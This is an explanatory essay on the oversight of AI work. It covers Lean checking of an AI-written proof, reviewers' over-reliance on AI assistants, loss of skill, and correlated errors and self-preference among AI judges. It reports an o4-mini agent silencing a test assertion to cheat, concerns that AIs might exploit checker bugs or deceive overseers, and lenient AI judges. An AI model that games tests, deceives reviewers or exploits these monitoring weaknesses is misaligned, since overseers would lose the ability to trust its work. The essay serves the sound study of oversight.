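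Alpöge instead released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which people and AI systems can write proofs for a computer to check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the fundamental rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel performs this check. It rejects any proof containing a step that does not follow, regardless of who wrote the proof or how they came up with it.

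Within a day, volunteers had confirmed that the proof was correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis was the right one. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiled without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same proof file.
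- The code proved that statement and not some other one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof was valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The checkers worked on an exported file that could not run any code, so malicious instructions in the original would have had no effect. This protection matters because it does not depend on Claude being honest. An AI trying to deceive the volunteers would still have had to produce a valid proof or find a fault in every checker.

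The checkers themselves can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, and that people worried an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen an agent try this unless asked to. Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others, and a public collection now has 36. Breitner also wrote one that comes with a mathematical proof that it can never accept a false theorem. Volunteers used it, along with other checkers, on the Riemann proof.

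People still have to confirm that the proof is of the right statement. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard discusses this in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. In October 2026 OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard writes that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had never said otherwise. A reader who saw only that the code had passed would wrongly think that the main result had been checked. Comparing two statements is still much easier than checking a proof, and here a harder proof does not make the comparison harder.

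### No such checker for a safe model

No program like the Lean kernel can check a verdict that a model is safe to release, because nobody has defined "safe" precisely enough. If someone did, people would still have to confirm that the definition captured what they cared about, which is the first of the two tasks that Bowkis and colleagues consider hard to supervise. Mathematicians, by contrast, already agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

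Experiments cannot fully replace the checker. *Automation collapse* considers a plan in which an AI invents new methods for making models safe, and people test the resulting models without trying to understand the methods. People would still need an argument for why a model that passes the tests is safe. Either they make that argument themselves, or an AI makes it and they have to check it. The essay mentions that this check could fail if a model can detect a flaw in some reasoning but cannot show it to a person, or if people are consistently wrong about some question in a way an AI can exploit.

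An overseer can still check some parts of a safety assessment without trusting the assistant. If the assistant says that a program has a security hole, it can supply an attack that works, and the overseer can accept the finding on that evidence, much as mathematicians can accept Alpöge's proof. But findings that can be checked this way mostly show that something is dangerous. A finding that nothing is wrong still depends on trust in the assistant, as Sol's "none" did at OpenAI.

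Even evidence of danger can need interpretation. *Automation collapse* describes an AI that tries many rewordings of a harmless request until a mostly well-behaved model does something bad. The bad behaviour is real, but the request may be so unlikely in practice that it reveals little about what the model would do on its own. The overseer has to know how the AI found the example to recognise this.

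### People make undetected errors too

Refusing AI assistance would not make a safety assessment reliable. Bowkis and colleagues say that human research also contains undetected errors, and the ether is one of their examples. Torres reports that on the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. People who write and review a safety assessment without AI still have to rely on stand-ins for what they want to measure, and they can still mistake ten versions of one argument for ten separate ones.

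Carlsmith suggests that human work may still be easier to judge than an AI's, because people rarely evaluate a colleague's research only by reading it. They also have some idea of whether the colleague was honestly trying to get it right, which is harder to know about an AI. But he notes that researchers disagree about which existing safety research is any good, so human judgement is not a firm standard.

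The five reasons therefore support refusing some AI assistance, but not all of it. They count most against letting an AI decide what conclusion a large body of evidence supports, because mistakes there are hardest to see. They count much less against using AI to look for flaws that a person can confirm. Overseers could also base their assessment on a few pieces of evidence that they understand well, which would make hidden connections easier to find. But someone has to choose those pieces, and as Bowkis and colleagues point out, if an AI chooses them, the overseer has to trust its judgement about what matters.

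## What assistance does to the reviewer's own judgement

People who can confirm a flaw for themselves still have to check. Several experiments suggest that people check less after seeing an AI's answer, or check in a way that favours it.

In the earlier example of o4-mini silencing an assertion, suppose an assistant reads the transcript first and reports that the edit was legitimate. A reviewer who accepts the report, but would have recognised the cheating alone, has over-relied on the assistant. If the assistant instead correctly reports cheating, and the reviewer dismisses the report because programmers sometimes delete assertions, the reviewer has under-relied on it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the goal as accepting correct output and overriding incorrect output case by case. It cites research in which people who overestimated their own skill relied on AI too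 little.

Over-reliance can have different causes. One is automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to anything that contradicts it. A reviewer with this bias might never open the bug report. Another is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A reviewer with this bias opens the bug report, but she looks for signs that the assertion was obsolete and passes over the suggestion to remove the duplicates. Confirmation bias would work the same way if a colleague, rather than a machine, had told her the edit was fine, or if that had been her own first impression.

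Telling reviewers to check more may reduce automation bias, but it may not help a reviewer who looks only for supporting evidence, because she will find more of it the longer she searches.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on a system's output. In the most detailed experiment on the subject, making people aware of this tendency was not enough to prevent over-reliance.

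### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues took their sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority rating as correct. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human-written fact-checks. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

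On all 1,918 sentences, the AI rater was right 87.7 percent of the time. The 475 online workers who rated the sentences alone were right 75.1 percent of the time, or 80.6 percent when the researchers took the majority view on each sentence. But on the 280 sentences that the researchers passed to people because the AI's confidence was low, the workers' majority was right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Using people's ratings for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3 percent overall. The gain is modest because those sentences make up only 14.6 percent of the set, so an improvement of 10.8 points on them adds about 1.6 points to the total. It may be slightly smaller on new sentences, since the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same data they used to measure the result.

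Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI could help people with the 280 sentences, even though it had done worse on them than people had. They recruited workers from the same pool, including some who had taken part in the first round, and divided them into ten groups of about 72. One group worked alone, and each of the others saw a different selection from the AI's output. Workers who saw AI output had read several warnings that it could be wrong or misleading. The table gives the percentage of correct ratings for three of the groups.

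| What the workers saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3 | 61.5 | 67.3 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86 | about 45 | 69.8 |

The 45 percent figure can be calculated from the others in its row, because the AI was right on 60.5 percent of these sentences (0.605 × 86 + 0.395 × 45 ≈ 69.8). Where the AI was wrong, workers who saw its reasoning and verdicts did worse than chance. Workers who saw only search results and quotations did about as well as people working alone where the AI was wrong, and better than them where it was right. No other display helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong.

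A verdict with a confidence score also made people less accurate where the AI was wrong. With the verdict alone, accuracy fell there too, but not by enough to rule out chance. Neither a bare list of search results nor a "debate" had a clear effect. The debate showed one full output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not. It was very long, and workers may have ignored it.

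There are several plausible reasons why reasoning did harm and quotations did not. The AI had low confidence on these sentences and was often wrong, and its reasoning led people to the same wrong conclusions. A confidence score gives people another reason to accept a verdict. A quotation leaves them to draw their own conclusion, and it may still be useful when the AI's is wrong. Workers who saw quotations also spent much longer on each sentence than those working alone, perhaps because they were following the links. Jain and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

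Another advantage of the quotations was that the AI could not invent them, because a program checked that each one appeared word for word in the search results, though no program checked the reasoning. An assistant that gathers evidence from a transcript would need a similar check on its quotations.

Offering money did not reduce over-reliance. In a separate test, workers could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80 percent of their ratings were correct. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse when the AI was wrong than workers offered the same bonus but no assistance.

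The display with the highest average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table held for other sentences, reasoning and verdicts would beat quotations once the AI was right in more than about 74 percent of cases. But average accuracy is a poor guide for an overseer, because a reviewer who agrees with the AI when it is right adds nothing to what the AI could do alone. The reviewer's value depends on the cases where the AI is wrong.

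### When the raters had practised

Jain and colleagues repeated the test of search results and quotations with 264 workers to get enough ratings for a majority view. The majority was right on 84.5 percent of the 280 sentences, which raised the combined accuracy of people and AI from 89.3 to 91.3 percent. Some of this improvement may have come from practice rather than from the quotations. The earlier figure used ratings from the first round, whereas the researchers opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, so many of the workers had already practised.

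A later wave suggests that practice mattered a great deal. It used the same pool of workers, who by then had more experience with fact-checking. Working alone, they rated 82.7 percent of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1 percent. On the 280 difficult sentences, they scored 74.1 percent without help, about the same as less practised workers had scored with quotations.

The quotations no longer made a measurable difference to these workers. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, reduced their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 percent. Dividing the work between people and the AI still helped. Overall accuracy was 90.3 percent with unassisted people and 90.5 percent with people who saw quotations, but only 88.9 percent with people who saw the fullest display.

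Practice is the likely explanation, but the researchers did not assign people to practise or not. Workers could take part in several of the experiments, and the less capable ones may have dropped out. An organisation that tests an assistant on new reviewers should not assume the result will hold for the same reviewers six months later, because as they get better at the task, the assistant can teach them less and has more opportunities to mislead them.

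It is also unclear how well the division of labour works outside fact-checking. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried it with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on questions from nine existing datasets. They excluded one dataset because the AI was almost perfect on it. On the others, the AI scored 68.9 percent and the majority view of online workers scored 49.9 percent. Giving people the questions on which the AI had low confidence raised the combined score to 69.3 percent, a gain the experiment could not distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so a perfect rule for dividing the work could have added at most about nine points.

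Three of the datasets tested whether someone could detect deception, which is closer to what overseers of AI agents have to do. On these, the AI's confidence did not predict whether its answer was right, so no confidence threshold could identify the cases where it needed help. This is unfortunate, because on two of the three, people and the AI tended to miss different things. People detected manipulation and signs of everyday fraud, while the AI detected technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations.

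Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where its confidence was low. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the AI alone. Most of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, and the improvement on those it got wrong was not statistically significant. People tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was correct, so offering an alternative did not reliably make them consider it.

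### Research that confirmed the answer

The workers in Jain and colleagues' study spent only a few minutes on each sentence. Reviewers with more time might catch more of the AI's mistakes, and Recchia and colleagues tested this in *Confirmation bias*. They first re-examined an encouraging 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who discussed difficult questions with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that people succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

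In 399 attempts at factual exam questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before giving a correct answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues think many people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them.

This strategy can produce good scores without any real oversight. Suppose a model gets 70 percent of questions right, whatever the topic, and a person knows the answers to 30 percent of them and accepts the model's answer to the rest. The person will score 79 percent (30 + 0.7 × 70) without catching any mistakes on unfamiliar questions. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the person will no longer outscore it.

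The reanalysis does not prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions may take longer to discuss. But the pattern did not appear in a second task, which asked about long stories that people had no time to read in full. People could not have known those answers beforehand, so the absence of the pattern fits the explanation.

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that few people could answer alone, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each had two possible answers. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited online discussed such questions with gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early version of the model behind ChatGPT. The discussions raised their accuracy from about 55 percent to 69 percent. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

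Participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73 percent, which was not significantly different from the model alone. In the extended version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that these participants did better than the others where the model was wrong, though they had not planned this comparison in advance. The researchers also looked at the 72 cases in which someone answered correctly although the model's original answer had been wrong. In 40 of them, the person had drawn contradictions out of the model or pieced the answer together by asking in different ways. In another 20, the model had given the correct answer this time. Neither kind of success would be possible with a model that was consistently wrong.

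The main experiment gave people more time and better pay. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers based in the United Kingdom answered 48 questions on the same subjects. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read an answer and explanation from gpt-4-0613, and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by the same model, to guide their research.

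The freelancers with the list scored 73 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Accepting every answer from the model would have given 75 percent. Doing research made people more confident in the model's answers, even on the 12 questions it had got wrong. One participant wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that the AI was correct. But 20 minutes may not be enough to find such information in an unfamiliar field.

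Experts judged that, for the questions the model had got wrong, only 39 percent of the suggestions it listed were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In the second of two rounds, the researchers offered $15 for each correct answer, but people's confidence in the model's wrong answers still rose after they did research.

This looks like confirmation bias, but the experiment could not isolate it because both groups saw the model's answer. Some of the added confidence may have been reasonable, since someone who has confirmed several claims in an explanation has some reason to trust it more, even if its conclusion turns out to be wrong.

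Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who researched the questions without an AI answer. They averaged 73 percent, about the same as the assisted groups. Two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, but two others scored 50 and 58 percent. The group was very small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. If the result held up, it would mean the AI's answers did not make people more accurate and probably made their mistakes more like the model's. Someone who is just as accurate without seeing the AI's answer would be more useful as a second check.

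### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

Other research is more favourable to assistance, at least on average. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), though there were signs that such results were more likely to be published. People with AI did slightly worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

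The first result is evidence against refusing AI assistance altogether. The second shows that people often fail to tell good advice from bad. Most of the experiments asked people to choose between fixed options, and the losses were concentrated in those tasks. A reviewer deciding whether an agent cheated is making the same kind of choice.

How well people and AI performed together depended largely on which was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If they are right, a weak reviewer may still gain a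 lot from an assistant but is unlikely to catch many of its mistakes.

Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average, perhaps because participants rarely found out whether they had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same research and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included any condition in which participants learned the correct answers. When people saw explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people had both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.30), but this estimate comes from few results and the true effect could be zero. None of the experiments varied only the feedback, so it may not be the cause of the difference.

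If feedback matters, overseers are in a difficult position, because they often get none. A reviewer who clears a transcript containing cheating may never learn of the mistake.

### Older models and inexperienced reviewers

The models in most of these experiments are very old. Jain and colleagues used a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the models that Recchia and colleagues tested date from 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues included no experiments published after June 2023, so many of the ones they covered involved simpler systems that classified images or predicted a number. The exact accuracies, and a threshold such as 0.62, should not be applied to current models.

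Better models probably leave people with less to add. Dividing the work gained 1.6 points with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.4 points with GPT-5-mini, although the tasks were also different. Over-reliance may also become harder to avoid, because someone who finds a mistake in one answer out of a hundred, rather than one in four, may reasonably stop checking. The mistakes that remain are also likely to be less obvious. These are guesses about current models, but one earlier result has held up with the newer GPT-5-mini, whose help was most useful where the model was right and did little where it was wrong.

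The studies are also limited by their participants. Most were online workers or freelancers without training in the subject, and none were professional evaluators reading an agent's transcript. Experts can also be misled, though perhaps less easily. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. METR's investigators also took some time to notice their analysis agents' mistakes.

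Experienced programmers also take shortcuts when they oversee coding agents. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), they treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do and assume that code that passes its tests is correct. These shortcuts save time and are often harmless, but a reviewer who relied on the test result would have missed o4-mini's cheating.

### Losing the skill

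Assistance might also affect how well people judge when they later work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors often measure the quality of these examinations by the share that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported results from four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help doctors find such growths. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after.

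A drop of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the design cannot show that the AI caused it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The periods were short and fell at different times of year, and once AI was available, the patients examined without it may have differed from those examined before. Other changes at the centres could also have contributed. A trial planned in advance can deal with some of these problems. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports one with doctors of different levels of experience.

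Reviewing transcripts is a different skill from spotting a growth on a screen, so the evidence from colonoscopy is only a reason to look for a similar effect in reviewers. A reviewer who always starts from passages that an assistant has flagged could get worse at noticing strange behaviour in an unmarked transcript. But working with AI doesn't always make people worse. The workers in Jain and colleagues' study improved over time, although many had seen AI output in earlier rounds.

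### Three precautions

The experiments give some support to three precautions. Overseers should judge a case before they see the AI's view of it, look at evidence before verdicts, and regularly review some cases without assistance.

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see an AI's advice has direct experimental support, though not from transcript review. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises 2021 experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people think before accepting the advice, for example by asking for their decision first, reduced over-reliance. People liked these arrangements less than easier ones, so an organisation that lets reviewers choose their own tools may end up with tools that encourage over-reliance.

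A quick guess before seeing the model's answer is probably not enough. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment gave such an estimate, but they had not yet done any research, and on average their estimates were only slightly better than even. A reviewer should therefore read the transcript and the bug report and write down a conclusion with reasons before seeing the answer. This is an inference, since the experiment did not compare people who researched before seeing the answer with people who researched afterwards. Reviewing this way saves no time, so overseers may be able to do it only for a sample of cases and for the most important decisions.

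A less demanding option is to show reviewers the evidence before the AI's verdict. Jain and colleagues tested showing search results and quotations without a verdict. This helped less practised workers on the cases where the AI had low confidence, and neither helped nor harmed practised ones. The researchers did not test showing the verdict afterwards. People may be less easily swayed once they have reached their own conclusion, but they might still abandon a correct one. An organisation could avoid that risk by recording the reviewer's decision, comparing it with the AI's verdict, and passing any disagreement to another person who has seen neither.

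Regular unaided practice has the weakest support. The case for it rests on the drop in the Polish centres and the improvement among Jain and colleagues' workers, but neither study tested whether a certain amount of unaided work preserves a skill. It may still be worth doing, because reviewing a few transcripts a week unaided is a small burden compared with losing the ability to check the assistant at all.

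However, reviewers have to find the work bearable. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz et al., 2026) describes eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the task repetitive and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. Letting them filter the conversations made the task more interesting, but they remained unsure whether their work mattered. Practising on transcripts that other people have already examined carefully would at least let reviewers find out whether they were right.

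## Errors the assistant shares with the system under review

Even a reviewer who doesn't trust an AI assistant too much can miss an error if the assistant makes the same mistakes as the system under review. Suppose o4-mini silenced the assertion because it wrongly took the check to be obsolete. An assistant that resembles o4-mini might read the transcript, make the same mistake and report that the edit was legitimate. Its agreement with o4-mini would bring the reviewer no closer to finding the error.

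An AI assistant and the system it reviews can make the same error even if both are honest, because shared errors, unlike collusion, require no motive. Two students who learned from the same faulty textbook will give the same wrong answer without copying.

### How much a second check adds

Take two checkers that look for cheating in the same transcripts. Call the share of cheating that the first one misses m1, the share that the second one misses m2, and the correlation between their misses r. An r of 0 means that their misses are independent, and an r of 1 means that they miss exactly the same transcripts. The chance that both miss a case of cheating is:

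m1 × m2 + r × √(m1(1 − m1) × m2(1 − m2))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) splits the chance that two models both accept a false claim into two parts: the chance if their errors were independent, and the amount that correlation between their errors adds. If each model misses 10 percent of false claims, the first part is 1 percent and the second is 9 percent multiplied by the correlation, r. At r = 0.5, both models miss 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 percent of false claims, halfway between the 1 percent for independent errors and the 10 percent for identical ones.

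Out of 1,000 cheating transcripts, the first checker misses 100. The second catches 90 of these if the two checkers' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), but only 45 if r = 0.5. The second checker is still useful at r = 0.5, but an overseer who assumes the errors are independent will expect 10 transcripts to get past both checkers when 55 actually do.

The same reasoning applies when an assistant checks the answers that the system under review gives to questions. If the two make different errors, the overseer will see that they disagree and can investigate. The dangerous cases are those in which both give the same wrong answer.

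### How alike models' mistakes are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how often models give the same wrong answer, using more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on the same multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, Helm, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong answers to each question would have matched a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for random picks.

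Random picking is a weak baseline, because a good test question has a tempting wrong answer that people would choose too. But the pattern across models is informative. Models from the same company shared more errors, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

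Comparing models of different accuracy is tricky, because good models agree often simply by being right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. For two models that are right half the time, it is 50 percent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

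CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probability each model gives to every option. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their wrong answers evenly. Suppose two models are each right 90 percent of the time on questions with four options. By chance, both will be right on 81 percent and will pick the same wrong option on another 0.3 percent (0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 3), so expected agreement is 81.3 percent. If they actually agree on 90 percent, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.813) ÷ (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A score of 0 means they are no more alike than unrelated models, and a score of 1 means they always agree. Unlike an older measure that treated any two wrong answers as agreement, CAPA counts them only when they are the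 same.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions made only a slight difference, and the researchers could not establish the cause. Their data are from early 2025 or before and cover only multiple-choice questions.

This trend does not make better models worse checkers. Two checkers that each miss 2 percent of cheating can jointly miss at most 2 percent, however similar they are, which is better than the 5.5 percent in the example above. But as models improve, a second model may miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

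### Judging work like one's own

Shared errors can distort comparisons between systems. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers to difficult questions were correct, without giving them the answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71 percent of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 41 percent to the Llama model's 51 percent. Across all nine judges, models that were more similar to the judge received higher scores. This was partly because they were more accurate, but the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

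Kim and colleagues describe how this can happen without favouritism. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself, so it scores weaker models too high. It scores stronger models too low, because it rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong. An overseer who uses an older model to assess a newer one could therefore underestimate the newer one's abilities.

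The effect can be strong enough to reverse a ranking. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested AI judges on search engines. For 97 queries, they created an ideal ordering by sorting the results according to human assessors' ratings, then compared it with the orderings from seven AI-based rankers. When human ratings were used to score the 2019 queries, the ideal ordering scored 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the best AI ranker scored 0.75. With ratings from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the scores were 0.86 and 0.95. All seven AI rankers scored above the ideal ordering under Gemini's ratings, although only one ran on a Gemini model.

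Balog and colleagues made the ideal ordering from human ratings, so it has a built-in advantage under them, and Gemini may have been right about some individual results. But a search engine's purpose is to find what people consider relevant. The researchers also had a Gemini model rewrite 4,000 documents, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not rate the rewritten versions as more relevant. It seems to have assessed relevance in the same way as the rankers, rather than favouring text written by AI. Gemini's ratings would have made a search engine that worked on different principles look worse than it was. If a developer also trained a ranker on such ratings, the evaluation would become circular.

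Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured it in eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors in the United States, then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written them. To avoid penalising a model for writing good answers, the researchers compared the rank a judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

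All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Telling them who had written each answer reduced this bias very slightly, so hiding names offers little protection. The bias was about the same with and without a list of criteria. Doctors have not yet finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't known whose rankings were closer to a doctor's.

The bias in ranking medical answers was strongest in GPT-5.6 Sol, at nearly three places. METR's investigators also found Sol too lenient towards OpenAI's agents. The ranking bias does not explain that leniency, especially since few of those agents were copies of Sol, but it is a good reason to test an assistant for leniency before using it to review its own copies.

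Other evidence is less one-sided. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three did neither. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge may choose its own wrong answer only because the question is too hard for it. A fair test compares how often the judge chooses its own wrong answers with how often it chooses similar wrong answers from an equally capable model. The judge shows self-preference only if it chooses its own more often.

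An AI judge can approve a wrong answer because it favors its own style or because it has learned the same falsehood as the system under review. Using a different model as the judge solves the first problem, but not the second if the new model has also learned the falsehood.

### An assistant from another developer

The usual advice is to pick an assistant from a different company. This prevents a model from judging its own output and should remove some quirks that come from one company's data and training methods. Three studies from 2026 measured how much it lowers the correlation between models' errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models on a mixed set of questions and a harder set. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on whether one sentence followed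 from another, contradicted it or did neither.

| Study | Same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Using an assistant from a different developer lowered the correlation between errors every time, but never by much. If two checkers each miss 10 percent of problems, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. An assistant from the same developer that missed only 5 percent would reduce that share further, to 2.9 percent, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

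Gorbett and colleagues found that using models from different developers had about as small an effect in practice. They mostly used simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairs of models from the same developer jointly accepted 9.8 percent of false claims, and pairs from different developers accepted 8.9 percent. With another type, the figures were 8.4 and 8.9 percent, so changing developer did not help. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent. An overseer therefore learns much more from testing a particular pair on cases with known answers than from knowing who made the models.

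Adding more models does not solve the problem either. Kohli's nine judges came from seven developers, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were still wrong 9 percent of the time. The two most similar judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

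"Wrong" here means different from the answer most of 100 people gave, and many items were ambiguous. But on items where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a large group fails together. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2 percent). The correlations between pairs predicted about 2.3 percent. The 5.2 percent figure is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems. The models may also have given different wrong answers, which would at least alert an overseer.

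AI models from different developers sometimes make the same errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and either of two Claude models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 70 percent of the time, roughly twice as often as chance would predict, though each pair had only 14 or 15 such questions. The models were usually confident in these answers, so sending only low-confidence cases to a person would have missed many of them. Possible causes include misconceptions that both models learned from similar training text, and faults in the questions.

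An overseer can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model separately about two opposite claims, such as that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the researchers found 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors this way, depending on the dataset. The test cannot reveal the rest, in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. In the o4-mini case, an overseer could ask each assistant in separate runs whether the edit was legitimate and whether it was cheating. The overseer would need to replace two assistants that said yes to both questions, but assistants that answered consistently could still be wrong.

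### What people add

A model's errors tend to resemble another model's more than they resemble people's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, 416 online raters judged 3,957 items from tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Claude Sonnet's and Gemini's. The gap was wider in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), where people and four AI models tried to identify synthetic images. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between models but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model.

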